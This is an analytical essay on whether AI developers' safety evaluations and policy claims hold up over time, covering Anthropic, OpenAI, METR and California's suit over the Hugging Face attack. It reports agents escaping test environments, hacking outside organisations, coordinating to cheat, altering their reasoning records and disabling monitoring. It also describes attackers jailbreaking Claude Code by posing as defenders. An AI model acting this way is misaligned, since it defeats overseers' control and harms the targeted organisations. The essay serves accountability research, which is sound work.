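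Anthropic said each lapse had been harmless. It said that it had used the three extra days to improve the tests, that the replacement tests were more accurate than the provisional ones, and that the models were still far enough from the thresholds. The first two reasons are plausible, but a company that missed every deadline could give them too, and only the third directly concerns safety.

No other developer has published a similar list, and this creates a problem for anyone keeping score. Suppose a company has *n* lapses, reports a share *r* of them itself, and outsiders discover a share *d* of the rest. The number the public knows about is

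*n* × [*r* + (1 − *r*) × *d*].

A careful company with 10 lapses might report 80% of them, while a careless one with 30 reports none. If outsiders discover one in ten of the unreported lapses, the public will know of about eight at the first company and three at the second. The careful company will look more than twice as bad, although it has a third as many lapses. An observer would need to know what share of lapses each company reports and what share of the unreported ones outsiders discover to calculate the real number, and nobody knows either.

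Self-reporting doesn't prove that a company is careful either, since it may report only small lapses. Anthropic described all of its own lapses as small. The 2024 disclosure does show that someone at Anthropic had compared the company's conduct with its policy, clause by clause. A company that has never done this may not know how many lapses it has had.

Anthropic concluded from the exercise that it needed to track its compliance better and make its rules more flexible. More flexible rules are reasonable if the old ones were pointlessly rigid, but they also mean that conduct that counted as a lapse in 2024 might comply with a later version of the policy.

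### When the standard moves

The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0. The executive summary of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) had called it "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 has no such language. GovAI's analysis describes the other changes.

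| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic implied that it would stop training or releasing models if it could not keep the risk acceptable | No such commitment |
| Later safeguards | Tiers for two levels beyond current capabilities | Measures for the next level only |
| Protecting models from theft by states | A requirement of the higher tiers | A recommendation to the whole industry |
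| AI research threshold | A model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| New documents | None | Risk reports every three to six months, and a roadmap of non-binding safety goals |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to try to match any competitor that had more effective ones at a similar cost. Its main argument for the rewrite was that the danger depends on what all developers do, so if Anthropic stopped while others continued, less careful companies would take the lead.

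The old promise was also weaker than it looked. A footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI write that many people still took the commitment as binding, and that Anthropic did not correct them. They first reacted negatively to version 3.0, but came to see it more favourably because they thought it better for a company to be honest about its limits than to leave in place a promise it would not carry out.

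The old rule may also have affected the tests. One reason Anthropic gave for the change was that the prospect of very costly safeguards, or even a pause, had given it an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed. If that incentive was real, the strict commitment made the evaluations less trustworthy, because the people judging the results worked for the company that would have had to add the safeguards or pause. Anthropic has not said that the incentive distorted any particular judgment.

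Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop responsible scaling policies with METR in 2023 and led the rewrite of Anthropic's, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that one original aim was to make companies work urgently on safeguards. He thought falling short had to be embarrassing for this to work, but the promise did not have to be unbreakable. However, a company that expects to fall short can avoid most of the embarrassment by changing the standard first. People may criticise the company for the change, as they did Anthropic, but they cannot count the shortfall as a breach.

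In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for AI research, which was the ability to replace an entry-level researcher, but admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out. It replaced that threshold with a much higher one the same month. This did not breach the rule in force at the time. However, anyone who wants to judge Anthropic by its 2024 rule now has to work out whether each later model would have crossed the old threshold, which Anthropic no longer tests for, and there is less evidence to go on with every release. The new threshold may well be better, since METR considered the old question too narrow, but a developer could improve its threshold and still keep reporting results against the old one for a year or two.

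Other companies have also loosened their policies. In April 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to lower its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts". "Weakened or dropped" can mean anything from adding an exception to deleting a promise, but for Anthropic and OpenAI, anyone can check the claim by comparing the old and new texts.

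### Test environments that failed

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved hundreds of OpenAI's agents and lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had misconfigured the evaluations and that the incidents went back to April, about three months before it disclosed them. Google's and Meta's models also got into other companies' systems during tests, according to the Swiss news agency AWP's report *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken*.

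Both OpenAI and Anthropic had switched off protections that they use on their public models. This is partly correct for a dangerous-capability evaluation, because refusals would hide what a model can do. But when testers remove the model's own restraints, the test environment has to provide all the protection, through isolation from the internet and monitoring that alerts a person. At OpenAI, both the isolation and the monitoring failed. According to Gioino, the company's own technical report shows that its monitoring did not flag what the agents were doing. Anthropic had been running its models without the safety monitoring it uses for public versions, although a better test score does not require turning that monitoring off.

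OpenAI also had a warning some weeks before the attack, according to an account by Carter Musheno that CSIS published and that draws on one timeline of the events. Models in training had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and had used shared computing resources to coordinate and cheat. OpenAI noticed when this caused an outage. It fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training, but within days the models had restored their means of communication. There were two quality-control errors. Someone had set impossible tasks without noticing, and the company then treated the result as a technical fault without asking why the models had behaved that way.

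These failures matter for the reliability of the tests as well as for public safety. A score is meaningful only if the tester knows what the model did to get it. OpenAI did not know that its agents had found a way out of the test environment. If it could miss something that large, it could also miss a smaller irregularity that raised or lowered a score. That inference is stronger for other tests in the same environment than for a set of biology questions, for example, where the model has no tools and no environment to escape.

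Investigators also had trouble establishing afterwards what had happened. Sam Manning, another GovAI researcher, said at the same briefing that the agents had tried to cover their tracks and alter the record of their reasoning. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to search the records "super, super unreliable". Testers often rely on records of a model's reasoning to decide whether it has cheated or deliberately underperformed. If a model can edit those records, a transcript that shows no sign of either is much weaker evidence than it used to be.

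L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by promising stronger controls on its agents, more isolated test environments and more resources for intervening quickly when a model misbehaves. OpenAI also published a technical report, commissioned independent ones, and paused training twice in three months. It says the new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and planned an independent review with METR.

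OpenAI's first round of changes was not enough. In September it disclosed another escape, which led to the second pause. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) says the company reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Some of these disclosures may reflect better detection, since a company that starts looking for such events will find more of them, including some that happened before its changes.

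*Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed by California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Nobody can say whether that is a high rate without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and how serious an event had to be to count. No other developer has a comparable public figure. OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI developer has identified. The state complains that OpenAI has refused to give details of the full set of incidents. The state used the admission against OpenAI in public within weeks, which companies will notice when deciding how much to tell a regulator.

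### What the law now requires

For most of this history, a developer that broke a promise about testing risked only its reputation. Some of what developers promised is now required by law.

| Law | Applies from | Main duties on testing and reporting |
|---|---|---|
| European Union, AI Act (rules for general-purpose models) | August 2025; the European Commission has had power to impose fines since August 2026 | Evaluate the most capable models, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents |
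| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, report serious incidents |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents |

Illinois's SB 315 sets similar duties to publish risk assessments. The European rules go furthest on testing because they require developers of the most capable models to run evaluations that reflect the state of the art. A voluntary code of practice describes how companies can comply with those rules. The American laws mainly require companies to write down their own procedures, follow them and tell the truth about them.

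SB 53 applies in full to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. They have to send the state regular assessments of the catastrophic risk from models they use internally, a risk that the public reports of 2025 mostly left out. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that a developer generally has 15 days to report an incident in which loss of control or unauthorised access causes injury or damage, and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and the law firm O'Melveny puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

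Requiring companies to report incidents puts honest ones at less of a disadvantage, because every company then has to disclose a larger share of its lapses. Some disadvantage remains, since companies still decide what counts as an incident, and those that monitor most carefully will still report the most.

#### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a company had violated SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models it rated "High" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this rating triggered a requirement in OpenAI's framework for special safeguards against the model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. SB 53 requires a company to follow its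 own framework, so failing to add the safeguards would break the law if the group's reading is correct.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. It conceded that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

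OpenAI may have intended this reading all along. But it published the clarification with the first model it applied to, when the choice of reading determined whether more work was required. A court or regulator would probably give less weight to an interpretation published then than to one written a year earlier.

The claim about autonomy shares a weakness with the biology reports. OpenAI admits that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relies on proxy tests and its experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the field in completing long tasks by itself. OpenAI treated the newer model as "High" for cyber as a precaution because it could not rule the danger out, but it treated the model as below the threshold for autonomy despite similar uncertainty. OpenAI might have had good evidence for treating the two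 risks differently, but the proxy tests alone are not conclusive.

The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the complaint remains an allegation. The law is limited because it lets companies write their own rules. Vague wording makes a breach harder to prove, and precise wording increases a company's legal risk. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called SB 53 a low floor because a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it.

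#### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

Bonta opened a formal investigation after the attack, subpoenaed OpenAI in September 2026 and sued on 16 November. The title page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. He alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to monitor its models and test them in secure conditions while failing to follow its own internal policies.

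The state is alleging more than a missing document or a late report. It has yet to prove its claims, but if it does, a court will have found that a developer's public description of its testing was false. OpenAI says it has made an extensive and open effort to understand the incidents and will keep working with the attorney general. Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's publications, which makes it harder to argue that the company hid everything, though it may still have promised more than it did.

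The financial penalties under the older laws look small. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* puts them at $2,500 per violation, so 400 violations would equal the maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53. But the state also wants a judge to order OpenAI to adopt secure test environments and monitoring, and to give up profits from practices the state considers unlawful. Either order could matter far more to the company than a fine.

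Adevărul's *Procurorul General al Californiei deschide o nouă anchetă după scandalul AI-urilor*, relaying Reuters, reports that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers over the same events. Reuters described this as the first formal American enforcement inquiry into the dangers of AI agents acting on their own. There is no federal equivalent of SB 53. The accord that six technology executives signed with President Trump in September 2026 commits their companies to "robust internal controls", but it is voluntary.

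OpenAI has argued that the existing duties miss an important part of the problem. In August 2026, it asked California to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to meet stronger security standards throughout development. It had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules would burden smaller competitors and could protect OpenAI's lead, but might be necessary anyway. The request fits what happened in July, when the damage occurred during a test that involved no users of OpenAI's public models.

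## How past claims compare with what came later

California's lawsuit depends on whether OpenAI tested its models the way it said it did. A developer can test as promised and still reach a wrong conclusion, and often only later events show the error. They can show it clearly only if the original claim was dated and specific enough to be proved wrong. Later evidence can then support the claim, contradict it or leave it unresolved.

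### Forecasts from March 2024

Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues (2024), in Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, tested the company's Gemini 1.0 models for four abilities: persuasion and deception, hacking, self-proliferation (copying itself and gathering the resources to keep running) and self-reasoning (understanding and changing its own set-up). They found no strong dangerous capabilities, only early signs of them. They also had professional forecasters estimate when a model would first score highly on such tests. The median dates fell roughly between 2025 and 2029, depending on the ability.

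The evidence on hacking fits that window. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, which is much harder than the practice challenges of 2024. The self-reasoning forecast also looks reasonable. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed most of Google's later self-reasoning tests in 2025, and a year later METR reported substantial situational awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol. But these were different tests, so they support the forecast only indirectly.

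It is still unclear whether past claims about self-proliferation were right. AI agents escaped from test environments in 2026, but escaping is only the first step towards surviving without help. METR concluded that spring that agents inside AI companies could not make an unauthorised operation very hard to stop. Claims about persuasion are harder to judge because test scores depend on who the participants are and what the model is trying to get them to do.

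The forecasters deserve only modest credit, because a window of about five years is easy to hit and they predicted test scores rather than harm. But they did estimate when models would reach capabilities they did not yet have, which most model reports of the time did not do.

### OpenAI's cyber ratings

OpenAI gave warning before it first rated a model "High" for cybersecurity capability. In November 2025, it judged that its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was below that threshold, but wrote in the model report that it expected its models to cross it soon. In December, it reported that scores on a set of capture-the-flag challenges had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High" on 5 February 2026, eleven weeks after its judgment on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

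The February rating supports the forecast, but it is a weak check on the November verdict because OpenAI made both judgements and gave the February rating only as a precaution. The July attack on Hugging Face is better evidence of what OpenAI's models could do by then, because the target was a real company. It is weaker evidence of what GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could do, because that model was much older.

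In spring 2025, OpenAI gave no figure for "sufficient" success at professional challenges, so readers could not work out how quickly its models were approaching the limit.

The "Critical" rating came seven months after the "High" one. OpenAI's November warning concerned the lower threshold and did not indicate when a model would reach the higher one. Britain's AI Security Institute gave some outside warning when it rated GPT-5.5, which preceded Astra, as the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks. Even so, seven months is a short time for a company to build and test much stronger safeguards. An accurate "not High" rating can be out of date within three months.

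### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A small number of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. The attackers had told Claude that it was doing defensive work for a legitimate security firm, and had split the attack into tasks that looked harmless individually.

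According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic had concluded six months earlier that Claude Opus 4 lacked dangerous cyber capabilities. Its policy at the time set no formal threshold for cyber, so the conclusion did not directly affect which safeguards the company had to apply. Anthropic had also argued that a model without certain exploitation skills was unlikely to carry out attacks by itself or help an expert much.

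The campaign contradicts the conclusion if "dangerous" has its ordinary meaning. The attackers mostly used common hacking tools rather than new exploits, and Claude scanned networks, tried passwords and sorted stolen data far faster than a human team could have. A test of difficult exploits would not have measured that help, because it is designed for attackers who lack skill, and this group apparently needed more staff.

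The narrower claim that Claude could not run a serious attack without people still holds. The attackers chose the targets and built the software that directed the model, and some of the passwords Claude listed as found did not work. Nobody outside the group knows how much the attackers could have achieved without AI. Nearly all the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which some security researchers criticised for publishing too few technical details for others to check its account.

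Anthropic's August 2026 risk report still did not list cyber risk among its main threats. Mowshowitz found this odd. He understood the argument that a cyberattack alone isn't catastrophic enough to belong there, but thought the company had to deal with the risk in practice.

### A filter that was off for eleven months

In the same risk report, Anthropic retroactively downgraded its verdict on known chemical and biological weapons, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's account on ai.rud.is. It did so after disclosing a gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The gap went unnoticed at the company for eleven months and affected conversations with contractors. The Next Web put the number of conversations at 133 million.

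Anthropic introduced these filters with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and in August 2026 it reported an eleven-month gap in them. The gap must therefore have been open in February 2026, when Anthropic published its first verdict. That verdict relied on the assumption that the safeguard was working, but part of it was not. The gap involved contractors, a much narrower group than the public, and it isn't evidence that any of them got dangerous help. Better capability tests would not have revealed it.

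### The pace of AI research at Anthropic

Anthropic's claims about AI research are the hardest to judge, though more is known about them than about any others. In a thread on the November 2025 report on Claude Opus 4.5, quoted by wunan on LessWrong, Hjalmar Wijk of METR warned that all of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability were close to saturation. The company's heaviest AI users had estimated how much AI increased their output, and the median answer was a doubling, while the mean was more than a tripling. Wijk suspected that these estimates were inflated, but he thought the report contained very little evidence against an imminent, dramatic acceleration.

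Such estimates may be unreliable. In an earlier METR experiment, programmers believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. In its May review of Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6, METR (2026) cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys.

Other data suggested a large effect. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used this figure in several standard economic models. If the new code was as good and as concise as the old, every model implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He stressed that colleagues at METR disagreed, and that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second person had.

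According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. In its September report on Claude Opus 5.5, the company again found that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of its research pace.

METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published two documents on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated how much AI R&D at Anthropic had accelerated.

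| Date (2026) | Anthropic's claim | Later evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Very low risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research | METR agreed in May, but not on the strength of Anthropic's evidence | Borne out so far |
| August | Low risk from automated research | METR agreed in November about the July models | Borne out so far |
| August | Research not yet twice as fast because of AI | METR found it plausible that the July models had crossed the early warning threshold | Undecided |
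| September | No sustained doubling due to AI | METR estimated about twice the old pace, mostly because of AI | Undecided |
| November | Internal use of Mythos 5.2 has not doubled the pace | Anthropic announced a day later that it had met its threshold, based on what it expected | Undecided |

The first two claims concern a small chance of a catastrophe. No catastrophe has occurred, but that would probably be true even if the risk had been several times higher, so the claims' status depends mainly on METR's agreement.

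#### What METR measured

METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. The scores of Anthropic's models rose at a fairly steady rate until about October 2025, and then at a faster one. METR estimated that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's overall judgement was slightly more cautious than the interval. It estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was now about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of part of METR's assessment, describes continuing disagreement within the team. METR found a clear acceleration surprising because research normally meets diminishing returns and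 depends on growing computing power, so other inputs would have to grow a great deal to speed it up.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR thought new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.) METR's best guess was that AI now causes about 80% of the acceleration.

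The staff's own estimates were much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the most capable internal model estimated they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into answering informal Slack polls, and because one person's gain doesn't translate directly into a gain for the company.

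A large speedup on some tasks can produce a much smaller speedup overall. Suppose AI makes researchers 12 times as fast at tasks that fill half their working day, and no faster at the rest. A day's work now takes 0.5 + 0.5/12 = 0.54 of a day, so they are about 1.8 times as fast overall. If they have to wait for experiments to finish, the company gains even less. So staff could be right about the tasks they had in mind, and Anthropic could still be right that its research had not doubled in speed.

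#### Why both findings could be true

Anthropic's September finding and METR's estimate appear to conflict because they include different models. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue for a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. METR also had the scores of three unreleased models. Anthropic finished training one in July, one in August or September and the last in September or October, so the September report can't have taken full account of the newest. Anthropic's report on Claude Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at about 1.7, and METR got 1.9 because it included the newer models.

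The statistical disagreement is also small. Mowshowitz gives the estimate in the Opus 5.5 report as at least 1.5. That figure, the later 1.7 and a full doubling all lie within METR's interval, so the interval is too wide to say confidently whether the pace had doubled.

The comparison also depends on whether "a doubling due to AI" means that AI caused all of the doubling. If it does, METR's central figures are consistent with Anthropic's claim. If the new pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.72 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). With the same 80% share, the total would have to reach 2.25 times the old pace before AI alone had doubled it. The upper end of the interval, 2.8 times, exceeds that. AI alone would then have raised the pace to 2.44 times the old one, which is inconsistent with Anthropic's claim.

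Anthropic's policy doesn't require AI to have caused all of the doubling, only to be a plausible explanation for much of it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that the policy measures the doubling against the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and had not seen the unredacted version. Cotra concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

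Her reading is reasonable, but it is less certain because METR compared the new pace with an average over the earlier period. METR warned that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the fastest sustained rate was 15% above that average, for example, using it as the baseline would lower the ratio from 1.9 to 1.65. The ratio could also be too low, because AI already gave some help in 2025 and a baseline without that help would be lower.

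The index could overstate or understate AI progress. It measures tasks that a computer can easily check, and AI may be improving faster at those than at choosing a research direction. But METR also saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and that the index had sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects.

One criticism of Anthropic applies under any of these definitions. METR compared the public August report with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A claim that the pace had not doubled could be literally correct and still give readers too low an estimate of it, which is a failure of reporting.

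Anthropic was slow to recognise the change, but outside experts, who had far less of the data, also underestimated it. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year.

#### What Anthropic removed, and what it has said since

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure and the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could freely publish its main conclusions and say which ones depended on the removed material. It warned that the public had to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal.

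METR had unusually good access when it made that judgement. It saw benchmark scores of unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys, and forecasts for a future model, and it interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic refused a few requests. Even with this access, METR and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to fit the evidence together, so publishing everything might not have ended the dispute. But it would have let people test the attribution to AI, which is the weakest step and has almost no public evidence behind it.

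Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what drives the acceleration were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. The second reason is serious, but it justifies redacting a description of a training method much better than it justifies redacting, say, how METR weighed the different causes. McCandlish also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis and where the company stands relative to its policy.

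Anthropic stated in the registration document for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra reported on 6 November. Soon afterwards, the day after the Mythos 5.2 report, the company announced that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. The announcement settles the question of compliance, but not whether AI had doubled the pace by September.

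The dispute matters because, according to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development by the time it reaches this threshold. If the company recognised the crossing a few months late, it spent those months without the full protections. METR also predicted that no significant bottleneck would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident and had changed its view several times during the study.

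### What a clean record proves

None of these cases ended in a catastrophe, and developers have released many models without one. That is less reassuring than it sounds. If each release carries an independent risk *r* of disaster, the chance of getting through *n* releases without one is (1 − *r*)^*n*. For thirty releases:

| Risk per release | Chance of thirty without disaster |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% |
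| 1% | 74% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 10% | 4% |

Thirty releases without a disaster are good evidence against a 10% risk of disaster per release, but they hardly distinguish a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk. Someone who initially thought 1% and 5% were equally likely should now put about 78% on the lower figure, which reduces their estimate of the risk from the next release from 3% to 1.9%. Ruling out a 1% risk per release at the usual 95% confidence level would take 299 releases without a disaster.

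The calculation also assumes that every release is equally risky. If the risk instead starts at 0.1% and grows by 15% with each new model, it reaches almost 6% by the thirtieth, yet the chance of a clean record across all thirty is still 64%. Most of the successes come from the early, weak models and provide almost no evidence about the latest one.

Near misses are more informative than catastrophes because they are more common, which is why aviation regulators study them. The espionage campaign, the eleven-month filter gap and the failures of test environments all ended without mass harm, so counting only catastrophes would record none of them as failures. Yet each showed that something the developer had relied on did not work.

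### When a record carries over to a new model

A favorable assessment of one model is evidence about the next only if the reasons for it still apply. Anthropic tried to make this explicit in its 2025 pilot sabotage report, arguing that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would also apply to future models within a specified scope (METR, 2025). Within months, it published a new sabotage report for Opus 4.6, which was sensible because part of the earlier case had rested on the clear errors Opus 4 made in long tasks.

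Such arguments are hardest to defend for stronger models. *Declare and Justify* (2024) sets out the assumptions a developer must make to conclude from current tests that future models will not become dangerous unnoticed. The developer must assume that it has identified the relevant threats, including those that only stronger models pose, and that the weaker ability it tests for is a prerequisite of the dangerous one. It must also assume that the gap between the two abilities is wide enough, and the tests frequent enough, for the warning to come in time. If it relies on forecasts, it must assume that those are accurate too.

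*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* describes two ways a weaker ability can fail to give warning of a dangerous one. The dangerous ability may follow so closely that it emerges before the next scheduled test. Or both may appear together, for example because the same improvement produces both, leaving no warning. For misuse, a sufficiently thorough test of the new model could still detect the danger, so the failure is most serious when a developer relies on the old results instead of testing again.

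The acceleration at Anthropic makes the timing problem worse. Suppose a warning sign would once have appeared 12 months before the danger. At 1.9 times the old pace, that gap shrinks to about six months, and at 2.8 times, to a little over four. Anthropic has committed to a risk report every three to six months. With a report every six months, the old gap would have contained two reports, but a four-month gap might contain none. Tests at each release help, but the most capable models now spend months inside the company before release, if Anthropic releases them at all.

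Requiring new tests only when training compute grows would not solve this. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* points out that better algorithms or further training can produce a dangerous ability with the same amount of compute. This concern is not just theoretical, since METR found that faster growth in compute did not cause the recent acceleration.

Changing the tests also makes past accuracy a weaker guide to current reliability. Anthropic's early verdicts on AI research rested on programming tasks with fixed thresholds. After its models saturated those tasks, the company relied on a survey, and then on estimates of its own rate of progress. Each change had a good reason, but a developer that is good at writing programming tests isn't necessarily good at estimating what caused a change in the trend of progress. Accurate verdicts from 2024 show only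 how the old method performed on much weaker models. A developer can keep results partly comparable by running the old and new tests on the same models for a while, and by applying the new method to its earlier models, as METR did when it plotted Anthropic's past models on a single index.

Honesty and care might carry over to later evaluations better than accuracy does, because they depend on the company rather than the test. But they also depend on incentives, which change. In 2024, Anthropic could say that its models were far below the thresholds without giving anything up. In 2026, finding that a model has not crossed a threshold can spare the company expensive protections, and it is about to sell shares to the public.

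The listing creates pressure to disclose risks as well as to reassure. American law makes a company liable to investors for misleading statements in a registration document, and Anthropic warned in that document that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Legal liability may have made the company more forthcoming there than its own safety policy did elsewhere. Someone relying on Anthropic's past candour would need to know which of its documents had been candid and what consequences it would have faced for an omission in each.
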